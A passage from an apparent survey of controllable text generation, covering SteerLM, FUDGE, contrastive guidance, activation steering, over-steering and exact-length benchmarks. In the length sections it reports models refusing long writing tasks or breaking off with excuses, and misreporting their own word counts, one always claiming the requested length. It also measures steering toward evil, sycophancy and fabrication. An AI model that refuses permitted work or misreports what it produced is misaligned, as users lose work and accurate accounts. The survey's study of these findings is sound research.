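The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ each add up to 1 over the ten responses. The weight $w_i$ is the share a response should have, and $b_i$ is its share under the current model, $q_\theta$. Training makes a response more probable if $w_i$ is greater than $b_i$ and less probable if it is smaller. At the start, $q_\theta$ equals $q'$, so every $b_i$ is 0.1, and a response with a $w_i$ of 0.3 becomes more probable.

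This could correct the model for every combination of scores, but Wang and colleagues used only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The marker was the same in every example of this stage, so a model that ignored it could have reached the same loss. The average score on MT-Bench, a set of demanding conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 8.17 to 8.28 over two rounds. This improvement in the answers isn't evidence that the model followed the marker.

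Requesting a verbosity of 2 may have had no influence on the length of SteerLM 2.0's answers. They averaged 1,472 characters, close to the average for HelpSteer2 responses, whose mean verbosity is almost exactly 2. That length fits the request, but the model trained without any scores averaged a similar 1,514 characters.

The method can be difficult to get working. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a version of SteerLM that used GPT-3.5 in place of the trained rating model. The resulting model drifted far from its starting point and reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The original SteerLM may not fail this way, because its scores were produced differently.

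More recently, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* that existing alignment methods usually push an attribute in a direction without reaching the exact intensity requested. The weak response to numeric scores that Zhang and colleagues found in *From Words to Widgets* fits this description, but their model had no special training on such scores, so they tested instructions rather than SteerLM.

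In the newest comparison with a SteerLM-style model, Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on their concept replies, once with the concept described in words and once with a list of feature groups and a level for each, as in SteerLM. By their count, the description successfully steered the model toward 47 of 50 concepts and the list toward 33. The training replies were the same, so the difference comes from the form of the request. A likely reason is that Pythia had already learned what the words meant but had to learn the feature groups and their levels from the replies alone.

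## Steering during generation, and what happens when it is too strong

Markers work only after developers have labelled data and trained a model on it. Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its predictions during generation. Most have a strength setting that a user can raise until the attribute appears, but raising it usually makes the text worse. The useful measure of such a method is therefore how much of the attribute it produces for a given loss of quality.

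### Reweighting tokens with a classifier

Suppose a model has written "Do you" in a question about tea or coffee, and the user wants formal text. Bayes' rule, applied to a single step, gives the probability of the next token under this request:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\frac{p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)}{p(c \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary prediction. The numerator is the probability that the finished text will be formal, given the text so far and the candidate token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so we don't need to compute it. We can just multiply the first factor by the numerator for each token and rescale the results to add up to 1.

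*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) estimates the numerator with a small classifier trained on the openings of labelled texts, where each opening gets the label of the whole text. A formal letter of 100 tokens becomes 100 training examples, from one token long to the full letter, all labelled "formal". The classifier learns to predict how a text will turn out, so it can steer the model towards an attribute several words before the attribute appears. For example, when Yang and Klein asked for text about space, the model wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Earth" was on the list of space words and "ship" was not, but "ship" made "Earth" more likely to follow.

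To save time, the classifier scores only the model's 200 most probable tokens. Yang and Klein acknowledge that, because of this shortcut and the classifier's errors, the method can't guarantee that the output has the requested attribute.

Say the model gives "want" a probability of 0.9 and "prefer" 0.1, and the classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so after rescaling "prefer" has a probability of 0.31. "Want" remains the more likely choice. To push harder, one can raise the classifier's value to a power $\lambda$, the strength:

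$$p_\lambda(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)^{\lambda}$$

At a strength of 3, the products are 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072 and 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512, and the probability of "prefer" rises to 0.88. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of "prefer" by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Only $\lambda = 1$ follows from Bayes' rule. A strength of 3 counts the same estimate three times, as if three independent classifiers had produced it. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, object that the exponent no longer has a Bayesian interpretation, particularly when a user wants less of an attribute. Yang and Klein mention a higher strength but, for the same reason, do not use it.

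### Three tests of FUDGE

FUDGE had two well-known predecessors. PPLM (2019) changes the model's activations at every step in the direction that an attribute classifier indicates. This requires access to the model's internals and a lot of computing time. GeDi (2020) uses a language model trained with markers as its classifier. It compares the text's probability under the attribute's marker with its probability under the opposite marker, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the comparison into a probability of the attribute.

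Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on poetry. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first line of each of the 154 couplets that end Shakespeare's sonnets. The model had to add a second line that rhymed, had the right metre and ended a sentence. FUDGE used one classifier for each requirement and met all three in 44 percent of cases. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task met them in 21 percent, while PPLM and plain GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 percent of the time, since the automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. FUDGE's control also made the grammar worse, lowering the average score from 0.52 for plain GPT-2 to 0.44.

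The second test covered seven topics, such as politics and space, with 60 texts for each. FUDGE received a list of words for the topic, and Yang and Klein counted how many related words from outside the list appeared. FUDGE averaged 0.59 of these words per text, PPLM 0.48 and plain GPT-2 0.22. In a direct comparison, crowd workers judged 74 percent of FUDGE's texts and 45 percent of PPLM's to be on topic, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent.

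A cruder method in the same test raised the score of every listed word at every step. It often ended up repeating the list, so it produced even fewer related words than plain GPT-2 (0.14), and its fluency rating was 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 4 for the other systems.

In the third test, translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English, a strength of 1 had little effect. A classifier trained on one part of a formality dataset steered the translations, and another, trained on a different part, scored them. The average probability of being formal rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Exact conditioning on formality would have made every translation formal. Some of the gain may not come from word choice, because Yang and Klein note that FUDGE often just corrected punctuation or capital letters. They also tried translating first and then rewriting the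 result with a style-transfer model. This raised the formality score to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, so the output had often lost the meaning of the Spanish.

### Comparing predictions with and without the request

A language model that understands plain instructions can replace the classifier. Rearranging the equation above gives

$$\frac{p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)}{p(c \mid y_{<t}, x)} = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

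The right side compares the model's prediction for a token with the request in the prompt and without it. A token that the request makes more likely is a token that fits the request. Contrastive guidance runs the model both ways at each step and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha$:

$$p_\alpha(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)\left(\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

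With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary prompting. If the request raises the probability of "prefer" from 0.1 to 0.31, $\alpha = 2$ raises it to 0.88. FUDGE's formula gives the same value at a strength of $\lambda = 3$, and in general the two match when $\lambda = 1 + \alpha$.

Dekoninck and colleagues write such combinations as arithmetic on models. If $M$ is the plain model and $M_\text{formal}$ is the same model with a request for formality, then $2M_\text{formal} - M$ is contrastive guidance with $\alpha = 1$. When asked for something interesting about pandas, $M_\text{formal}$ began by calling them "fascinating creatures", while the combined model gave the animal's scientific name, *Ailuropoda melanoleuca*. In the same notation, FUDGE is a model plus a classifier.

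In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chat model before the user's first message. They contrast the developer's prompt with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". The table shows results for five open models, in percent, at $\alpha$ = 0, 1 and 2. The first results column gives the share of checkable instructions, such as length limits, that a model followed under strict scoring. The other two columns come from a test in which the system prompt restricts the model to one field, such as medicine, and tells it to refuse everything else.

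| Model | Instructions followed | Questions in the field accepted | Other questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.8, 65.0, 60.3 | 53.3, 36.5, 25.1 | 65.5, 76.2, 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.9, 68.0, 61.0 | 88.8, 83.8, 75.0 | 33.1, 46.5, 59.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.3, 70.4, 65.6 | 90.4, 79.9, 73.1 | 51.9, 61.3, 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8, 80.3, 76.7 | 98.9, 72.5, 43.9 | 17.9, 60.6, 80.7 |
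| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9, 81.5, 73.9 | 80.3, 66.0, 61.0 | 50.3, 75.5, 77.2 |

Instruction following improves for every model at $\alpha = 1$, by an average of 3.1 points based on the paper's table, though its text gives 5.2. At $\alpha = 2$, four of the five models do worse than with ordinary prompting.

Acceptance of legitimate questions falls for all five models, although the paper describes it as stable. At $\alpha = 2$, Llama refuses more than half of the questions it should answer. Part of the apparent improvement in following the system prompt is a general increase in refusals.

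The results depend heavily on the contrasting prompt. When Dong, Hu and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Llama at $\alpha = 3$ refused 62.8 percent of the off-topic questions and still accepted 96.2 percent of the legitimate ones. With the default prompt, acceptance had fallen to 72.5 percent at a similar refusal rate (60.6 percent). However, with the new prompt Llama refused only 4.8 percent of the off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 15.4 percent with the default.

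Another test asked models to solve maths problems in the role of a weak student. With ordinary prompting, Qwen 2.5 14B ignored the role and got 91 percent right. Guidance lowered this to 31.5 percent at $\alpha = 1$ and 11 percent at $\alpha = 2$, as intended. But its accuracy in the role of a strong student also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 percent at $\alpha = 2$, which suggests that guidance does more than strengthen the requested role.

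Guidance roughly doubles the computation, because the model makes two predictions for each token, but it makes the wording of a prompt less important. Across five phrasings of the same instructions for Qwen 2.5 7B, strict accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 percent with ordinary prompting and from 65.0 to 68.6 percent at $\alpha = 1$. Dong, Hu and colleagues suggest starting between 0.5 and 1, and going higher only when the request conflicts with a model's training to be helpful.

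### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering intervenes earlier in the computation, before the model has produced any token probabilities. The standard recipe has four steps:

1. Collect texts that have the attribute and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. The result is the steering vector $v$.
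4. During generation, add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at that layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength.

The recipe assumes that the model represents the attribute as a direction, so that moving the activations along it changes the amount of the attribute and little else. Researchers can also train the vector directly or take it from a sparse autoencoder. The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$ and the typical size of the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore scales each vector to length 1 and multiplies it by the largest value measured along the attribute's direction in a set of sample texts. A steering factor of 1 then corresponds to the attribute's strongest occurrence in those texts.

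### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail for many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of two-option questions about traits and opinions. For each question, they measured the model's preference as the difference between its raw scores for the two answers. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and used the slope of preference against strength to measure how the model responded to steering. The slopes varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets they were negative for almost half of the questions. Where the slope was negative, steering toward a trait made the model less likely to choose the answer that showed it.

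Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the trait. A vector could work better when the desired answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to find the vectors. They also added instructions encouraging or discouraging the trait to the prompts. Vectors found without these instructions usually still worked, but less well on average, especially for Qwen.

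Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They used 36 such datasets and seven ways of prompting Llama 2 7B when collecting activations. The average effect was positive for every way of prompting, but steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset.

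Each training question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the differences pointed in similar directions. If they were scattered, the average was a poor guide to any single question. A developer can check how well the differences agree before steering, so disagreement is a useful warning sign.

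Both studies measured small changes in a model's preference between two short answers. They counted a question as a reversal even if the change was tiny and the model's choice stayed the same. So they don't show how often steering would move a whole letter or summary the wrong way.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods on longer texts. It tests 500 concepts on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that include it, and the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions served as examples without it. The researchers then used each method to add the concept to answers to ten unrelated instructions. They tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five of the instructions and reported results on the other five.

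A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_\text{concept} + 1/s_\text{instruction} + 1/s_\text{fluency}}$$

It is 0 if any of them is 0. These are the averages over both models and two layers in each, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts:

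| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

An answer that gets at least one point on every criterion scores between 1 and 2, and any other answer scores zero. The standard steering recipe averaged 0.239, so only 12 to 24 percent of its answers avoided a zero, even at the strength that had worked best for each concept. With prompting, 45 to 89 percent avoided a zero.

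Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels account for much of the low score of sparse autoencoders. When they matched the features to tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength separately for each feature, the scores for several of the site's forums came close to the one that Wu and colleagues report for LoRA. But LoRA was tested on different concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the old ones. Prompting still scored higher than the sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled" damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

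In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied why prompting works so well by measuring how much a prompt changes the activations at each token. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas standard steering applies the same strength to every token. They trained a steering method that calculates a separate strength for each token from its activations and acts at every layer. On AxBench's tasks for layer 20, it scored 1.120 with the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 compared with 0.731 with the smaller one. However, relevance to the instruction dropped noticeably with the smaller model.

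The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of request. In the same researchers' tests of formatting instructions, the 9B Gemma complied in 85.7 percent of cases when prompted and 71.9 percent with their best steering method. Some of these instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single steering direction can't express that number. Combining steering with the prompt raised compliance to up to 93.1 percent.

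*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split by type of attribute. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes knowledge as well as tone. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Two kinds of prompting averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. Zhou and colleagues also found that, for the graded attributes discussed earlier, prompting usually came closer to the requested level than representation engineering.

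### How over-steering sets in

Adding a third option, "hereby", to the tea-or-coffee example can show why increasing the steering strength eventually ruins a text. The word is formal but makes no sense after "Do you". Its base probability is 0.001, subtracted from that of "prefer", and the classifier gives it 0.99 because texts containing "hereby" are nearly always formal. In the table, the attribute score is the average classifier value of the chosen token. Surprise is how improbable the chosen token is on average under the unsteered model, in bits, and is a rough measure of lost quality.

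| Strength $\lambda$ | "want" | "prefer" | "hereby" | Attribute score | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 9.0 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "prefer" rises, peaks and then falls as the most extreme word available replaces it. The attribute score keeps improving throughout, so anyone who looked only at that score would choose the setting that produces "Do you hereby".

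In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that activation steering has the same pattern in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of words. Most of the target concept's words become more likely up to some strength and less likely after it, while the few words most typical of the concept keep becoming more likely. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. The model's average loss on ordinary text is U-shaped around zero strength. For small strengths, the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the strength $\alpha$, so doubling the strength quadruples it. The concept's probability typically grows in proportion to $\alpha$ at first, so a little steering adds little loss, and each further increase adds more loss for the same gain in probability.

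They then measured these curves in eleven real language models, and the loss had the predicted U shape in all of them. A judge model assessed the presence of the concept in sampled answers. The concept's presence mostly followed the S-curve, but sometimes departed from it when punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the output degenerated.

At very high strengths, the loss stops rising because the model no longer uses the prompt. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. If two prompts have the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), adding 100 times the vector (1, 0) to both gives (103, 4) and (96, 3). Rescaled to length 1, these become (0.999, 0.039) and (0.999, 0.031). The activations are now nearly identical, so the model predicts nearly the same tokens for both prompts. With a vector for mathematics and a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens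 included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean".

Other experiments show the decline before that point. In AxBench, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as strength increased for every steering method. At the earlier layers, the presence of the concept eventually fell too. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question. The score for the requested type rose with strength for all seven and peaked above 0.9 for four of them, but fluency and format deteriorated at high strengths.

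A developer who tests a steered model only on standard benchmarks could approve a steering strength that makes its answers incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B toward and away from personality traits and found that coherence could collapse without a matching decline in scores on tests of knowledge, fluency or instruction following. The collapse came earlier and was steeper when the vector pushed toward an extreme persona than when it pushed toward neutral behaviour.

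### Comparing methods at equal quality

Stronger steering increases the attribute but lowers quality, so a method can look better in a comparison just because it was run at a higher strength. A fair test compares the attribute at equal quality, or quality at an equal level of the attribute. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal coherence on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each steering method, they searched for the strengths that put coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolated the trait score between them. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B at two coherence targets, 80 out of 100 and the level that prompting achieved.

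| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors with constant strength, all layers | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the standard recipe seems slightly better than prompting, with a score of 74.8 against 71.6. But when its text must be as coherent as the prompted text, it scores less than half as high as prompting. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether the comparison accounts for text quality. The table also shows that token-specific strengths help a lot when steering acts on one layer but hardly matter when it acts on all layers.

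*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a threshold instead. It reports each method's highest attribute score at any strength that keeps fluency and adherence to the prompt both above 85 out of 100. It also plots the whole curve of attribute against quality, which is more informative because the best method can change along the curve. The paper's own method leads over most of the range, but a rival, Linear-AcT, does better in a narrow band where fluency is extremely high and the attribute is moderate. That end of the curve is the relevant one for developers who can't accept any visible loss of quality.

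### Choosing the strength automatically

The simplest way to choose a strength is to try several. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the point at which the output clearly degenerates or stops depending on the prompt, and searching only below it. The best choice in that range is the strength that produces the most of the attribute while keeping the model's loss under a set limit. But their theory implies that the best strength varies by prompt, so a single value will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

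Several methods therefore adjust the steering strength as the model writes, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a number of them. One, Dynamic Activation Composition, compares the model's next-token predictions with no steering and with maximum steering. It steers strongly where the predictions differ a lot and hardly at all where they are similar. In the middle of a fixed phrase, for instance, formality doesn't affect the next word, so the method hardly steers. Heyman and Vandeputte measured a similarly uneven effect from a prompt. Another method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, and steers more when the probe detects less of the attribute.

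Other rules depend only on the position in the text, and either steer just the first few tokens or start strongly and fade out. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes fading because constant steering made outputs repetitive. A strong start can set the direction of the text, and the model can then continue without interference.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that most adaptive methods still have settings, such as the maximum strength, that developers must tune by generating and evaluating many texts. Dynamic Activation Composition also needs two predictions per token, as contrastive guidance does. The 2026 paper's alternative uses a small set of example prompts and answers to learn how strongly to steer each layer in a given context.

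Most of these rules aim for as much of an attribute as possible without damaging the text, but a user who asks for a moderately formal letter wants a particular amount. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the steering strength that best matches a model's answers to the values of a given country, which surveys place at a point on a two-dimensional map. The researchers computed a steering vector from 180 questions, tried different strengths on another 120, and kept the one that brought the model closest to the country's point. This minimizes control error directly and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. The search must be repeated for every model and country, because a strength that is too weak for one combination can overshoot for another.

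## Requests for an exact length

A request for "exactly 200 words" is unambiguous, unlike one for a "moderately formal" letter. A program can measure the control error by counting the words in the output and subtracting the target, without a reference output, classifier or judge model. Most topics also allow texts of many lengths, so the task itself is rarely the reason for a miss.

### LIFEBench and its two measures

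*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests of this kind. It used 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarize. Each task was combined with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese), and three kinds of request ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 requests.

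Length deviation is the error as a share of the target. For an output of $\ell$ words and a target of $L$,

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\ell - L}{L}$$

Averages of this measure can mislead, because an output that is 20 percent too long cancels one that is 20 percent too short. The length score avoids this by converting each deviation into a number between 0 and 100. For "equal to" requests,

$$\mathrm{LS} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

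An output that is 20 percent too short scores $100e^{-1}$, or about 37, while one that is 20 percent too long scores $100e^{-0.4}$, or about 67. The penalty for short outputs is larger because a user can cut extra text but would have to write missing text. A score of 60 corresponds to an output about 10 percent too short or 26 percent too long.

Because of this asymmetry, a model can score higher by writing longer outputs, without becoming more accurate. Suppose half of a model's outputs are 20 percent too short and half are 20 percent too long, for an average score of 52. If every output were longer by 20 percent of the target, half would be the exact length requested and half would be 40 percent too long. The average score would rise to 72, even though the average size of the error would still be 20 percent.

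For "at most" requests, outputs within the limit score 100 and longer ones lose points. For "at least" requests, only outputs shorter than the minimum lose points.

### How the models of 2025 scored

The table shows average length scores for five of the 26 models, followed by those of two invented models that always write the same number of words.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
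| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |
| Always writes 512 words | 12.7 | 51.4 | 61.3 |
| Always writes 16 words | 11.6 | 100 | 11.6 |

Only three of the 26 models scored 60 or higher on requests for an exact length. "At most" requests were far easier, with 19 models scoring above 90.

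A model can meet a length limit without adjusting its output to that limit. A hypothetical model that always writes 16 words would get a perfect score on "at most" requests, because 16 is the smallest limit in the test. Mistral 7B's score on "at least" requests is barely higher than the score of a model that always writes 512 words.

The same is true of GPT-4o at long lengths. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, it wrote about 1,150 on average, 86 percent too few, and scored 1.6. When asked for "at most 8,192 words", it scored 100, so only the exact request showed that it could not produce the longer text.

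Scores also depended heavily on the requested length. GPT-4o scored 69 at 1,024 words but only 16.5 at 2,048. The best model, o3-mini, scored 96.7 at 16 words and 66.9 at 4,096, but fell to 16.7 at 8,192.

### Why models miss the target

One possible reason models miss a requested length is that they miscount words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to add their own word count at the end of each text. Models tended to write too much and report too low a count on short requests, and to write too little and report too high a count on long ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested length regardless of the actual length.

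*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three small open models estimated the length of their own summaries, their errors grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts more accurately than token counts. It also came closer to word targets, missing them by an average of 33 words, compared with 109 tokens for token targets.

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) tested eleven models on counting the words in sentences of one to ten words. Average accuracy was at least 95 percent for sentences of one or two words and under 20 percent for sentences of ten. However, the prompt asked how many "tokens" the sentence contained, while the correct answer was the number of words, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

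Training a model to count words does not by itself improve its control of length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models only to count the words in a given text, then tested them on LIFEBench targets below 4,000 words. The length score of Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and that of Qwen2.5 3B from 46.0 to 46.8. When reinforcement learning for length followed the counting training, the models scored 3.9 points higher on average than with reinforcement learning alone.

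They also found that a simple regression could estimate the length of a finished response from a model's activations. This worked from the second layer on at the last token, and from about the tenth layer on at the first token, before the text existed. The activations therefore contain some information about both planned and actual length. This doesn't prove that models use that information, since a token's position in the text is already a good indicator of how many words came before it.

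The wording of the request also affects compliance. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared a plain request for a given number of words with versions such as "Use no word count except N", which set the same task and target. Models complied with the plain request about 49 percent of the time, and with the "avoid" and "exclude" versions 12 to 30 percentage points less often. Some of these versions led models to write too little, and one often produced extremely short outputs. Since all the versions required the same counting, part of the error comes from how models interpret the request.

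For long targets, the main problem in 2025 was that models stopped early. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe "lazy strategies", such as refusing the task or breaking off with an excuse. These became much more common above 4,096 words and averaged more than 10 percent of outputs at 8,192. But if a tenth of the outputs were empty and the rest were exact, the average shortfall would be only 10 percent, far below GPT-4o's 86 percent. Most of the shortfall must come from texts that end too soon.

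A lack of long examples in training is a plausible reason. LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on long texts, scored 26.1 at 8,192 words, compared with 3.7 for the original. But it scored only 21.1 at 16 words, compared with 47.0 for the original, and its average over all ten targets was also lower, so the extra training made the model write more without making it better at following the requested length.

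The type of task and the length of the input have smaller effects than the target length. Summarization had the lowest score for 19 of the 26 models. Its source texts had 10,000 to 15,000 words, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested input length separately by cutting the same texts to different lengths and asking for a continuation. Longer inputs lowered the scores of 21 models, by at most 13.6 points. By comparison, GPT-4o's score fell 52.5 points when the target doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 words.

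### Models from 2026

Newer models still miss long word-count targets by wide margins. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) gave five models 10,272 story prompts, each asking for "approximately" a certain number of words. The targets averaged 6,242 words, with a median of 5,000.

| Model | Average length | Average difference from target | Average size of error | Within 10% of target |
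|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | +575 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | −3,089 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | −2,968 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | −3,296 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | +409 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.4 had the largest average error and the fewest stories near the target length. It also had the smallest average difference from the target, 409 words or less than 7 percent of the average target, but only because stories that were too long offset those that were too short. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek wrote only about half as much as requested.

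Length limits have become a harder test than they were in 2025, because the newest models write so much without one. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on writing military planning briefs from long packets of documents. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words and stated that any text beyond it would be discarded. Thirteen of the 20 models exceeded the limit at least once, and 289 of the 660 briefs (44 percent) were too long. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs, averaging 3,654 words, and Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30, averaging 5,239.

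The researchers also ran every model without the 3,000-word limit, which shows whether the limit affected length. GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words without the limit and 2,333 with it, and the longest under the limit had 2,504, which is clear evidence of control. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never exceeded the limit, but its briefs averaged fewer than 1,800 words without it and 2,090 with it, so if anything, mentioning 3,000 words made them longer.

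GPT-6 Astra left more than a fifth of its 3,000-word limit unused, although the prompt asked for thoroughness. Its briefs scored 0.485 for content with the limit and 0.562 without it. Part of that loss is unavoidable in a shorter brief, but another 667 words would have left room for some of the missing points. The test never asked for an exact length, so it doesn't show how closely GPT-6 Astra could match a request for exactly 3,000 words.

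### Counters, countdowns and revision

When a model doesn't track length accurately, a program can do so instead. Without changing the model, Xiao and colleagues paused generation after each sentence and inserted a note of the length so far. For Qwen3-8B summaries with targets of 100 to 400 words, the share of outputs within 10 words of the target rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the average error fell from 61 words to 21. In short biographies, the share rose from 9 to 74 percent. A judge model's quality ratings barely changed in either case.

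This is better evidence that counting matters than any test of self-reported lengths, because the only changes were the information available to the model and an explanation of it in the prompt. Even with the counter, more than half of Qwen3-8B's summaries missed by over 10 words. The smaller Qwen3-4B hit token targets more often with the counter, but its average error rose from 58 to 61 tokens for summaries and from 80 to 93 for biographies, so its remaining misses must have been larger. On general questions, the models sometimes met the required length by giving a worse answer, which further training largely corrected.

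Xie and Lee's prompt tells the model to write a number before every word, counting down from the target length to zero, and a program removes the numbers afterwards. The model only has to count down by one each time. When GPT-4.1 could write about anything, with targets from 1 to 1,000 words, the prompt raised the share of outputs with exactly the right length from 1.9 to 94.2 percent.

Results were weaker on ordinary tasks. On LIFEBench's requests for an exact length, GPT-4.1's length score rose from 62.9 to 85.9, but only 39 percent of its outputs had exactly the right length. The average deviation increased for three of the seven models tested there. Writing a number before each word also makes the raw output much longer and can make the text worse. The next table compares several methods used with GPT-4.1 on a set of varied instructions. Another model, o4-mini, rated the answers out of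 10.

| Method | Exactly the right length | Extra model calls | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
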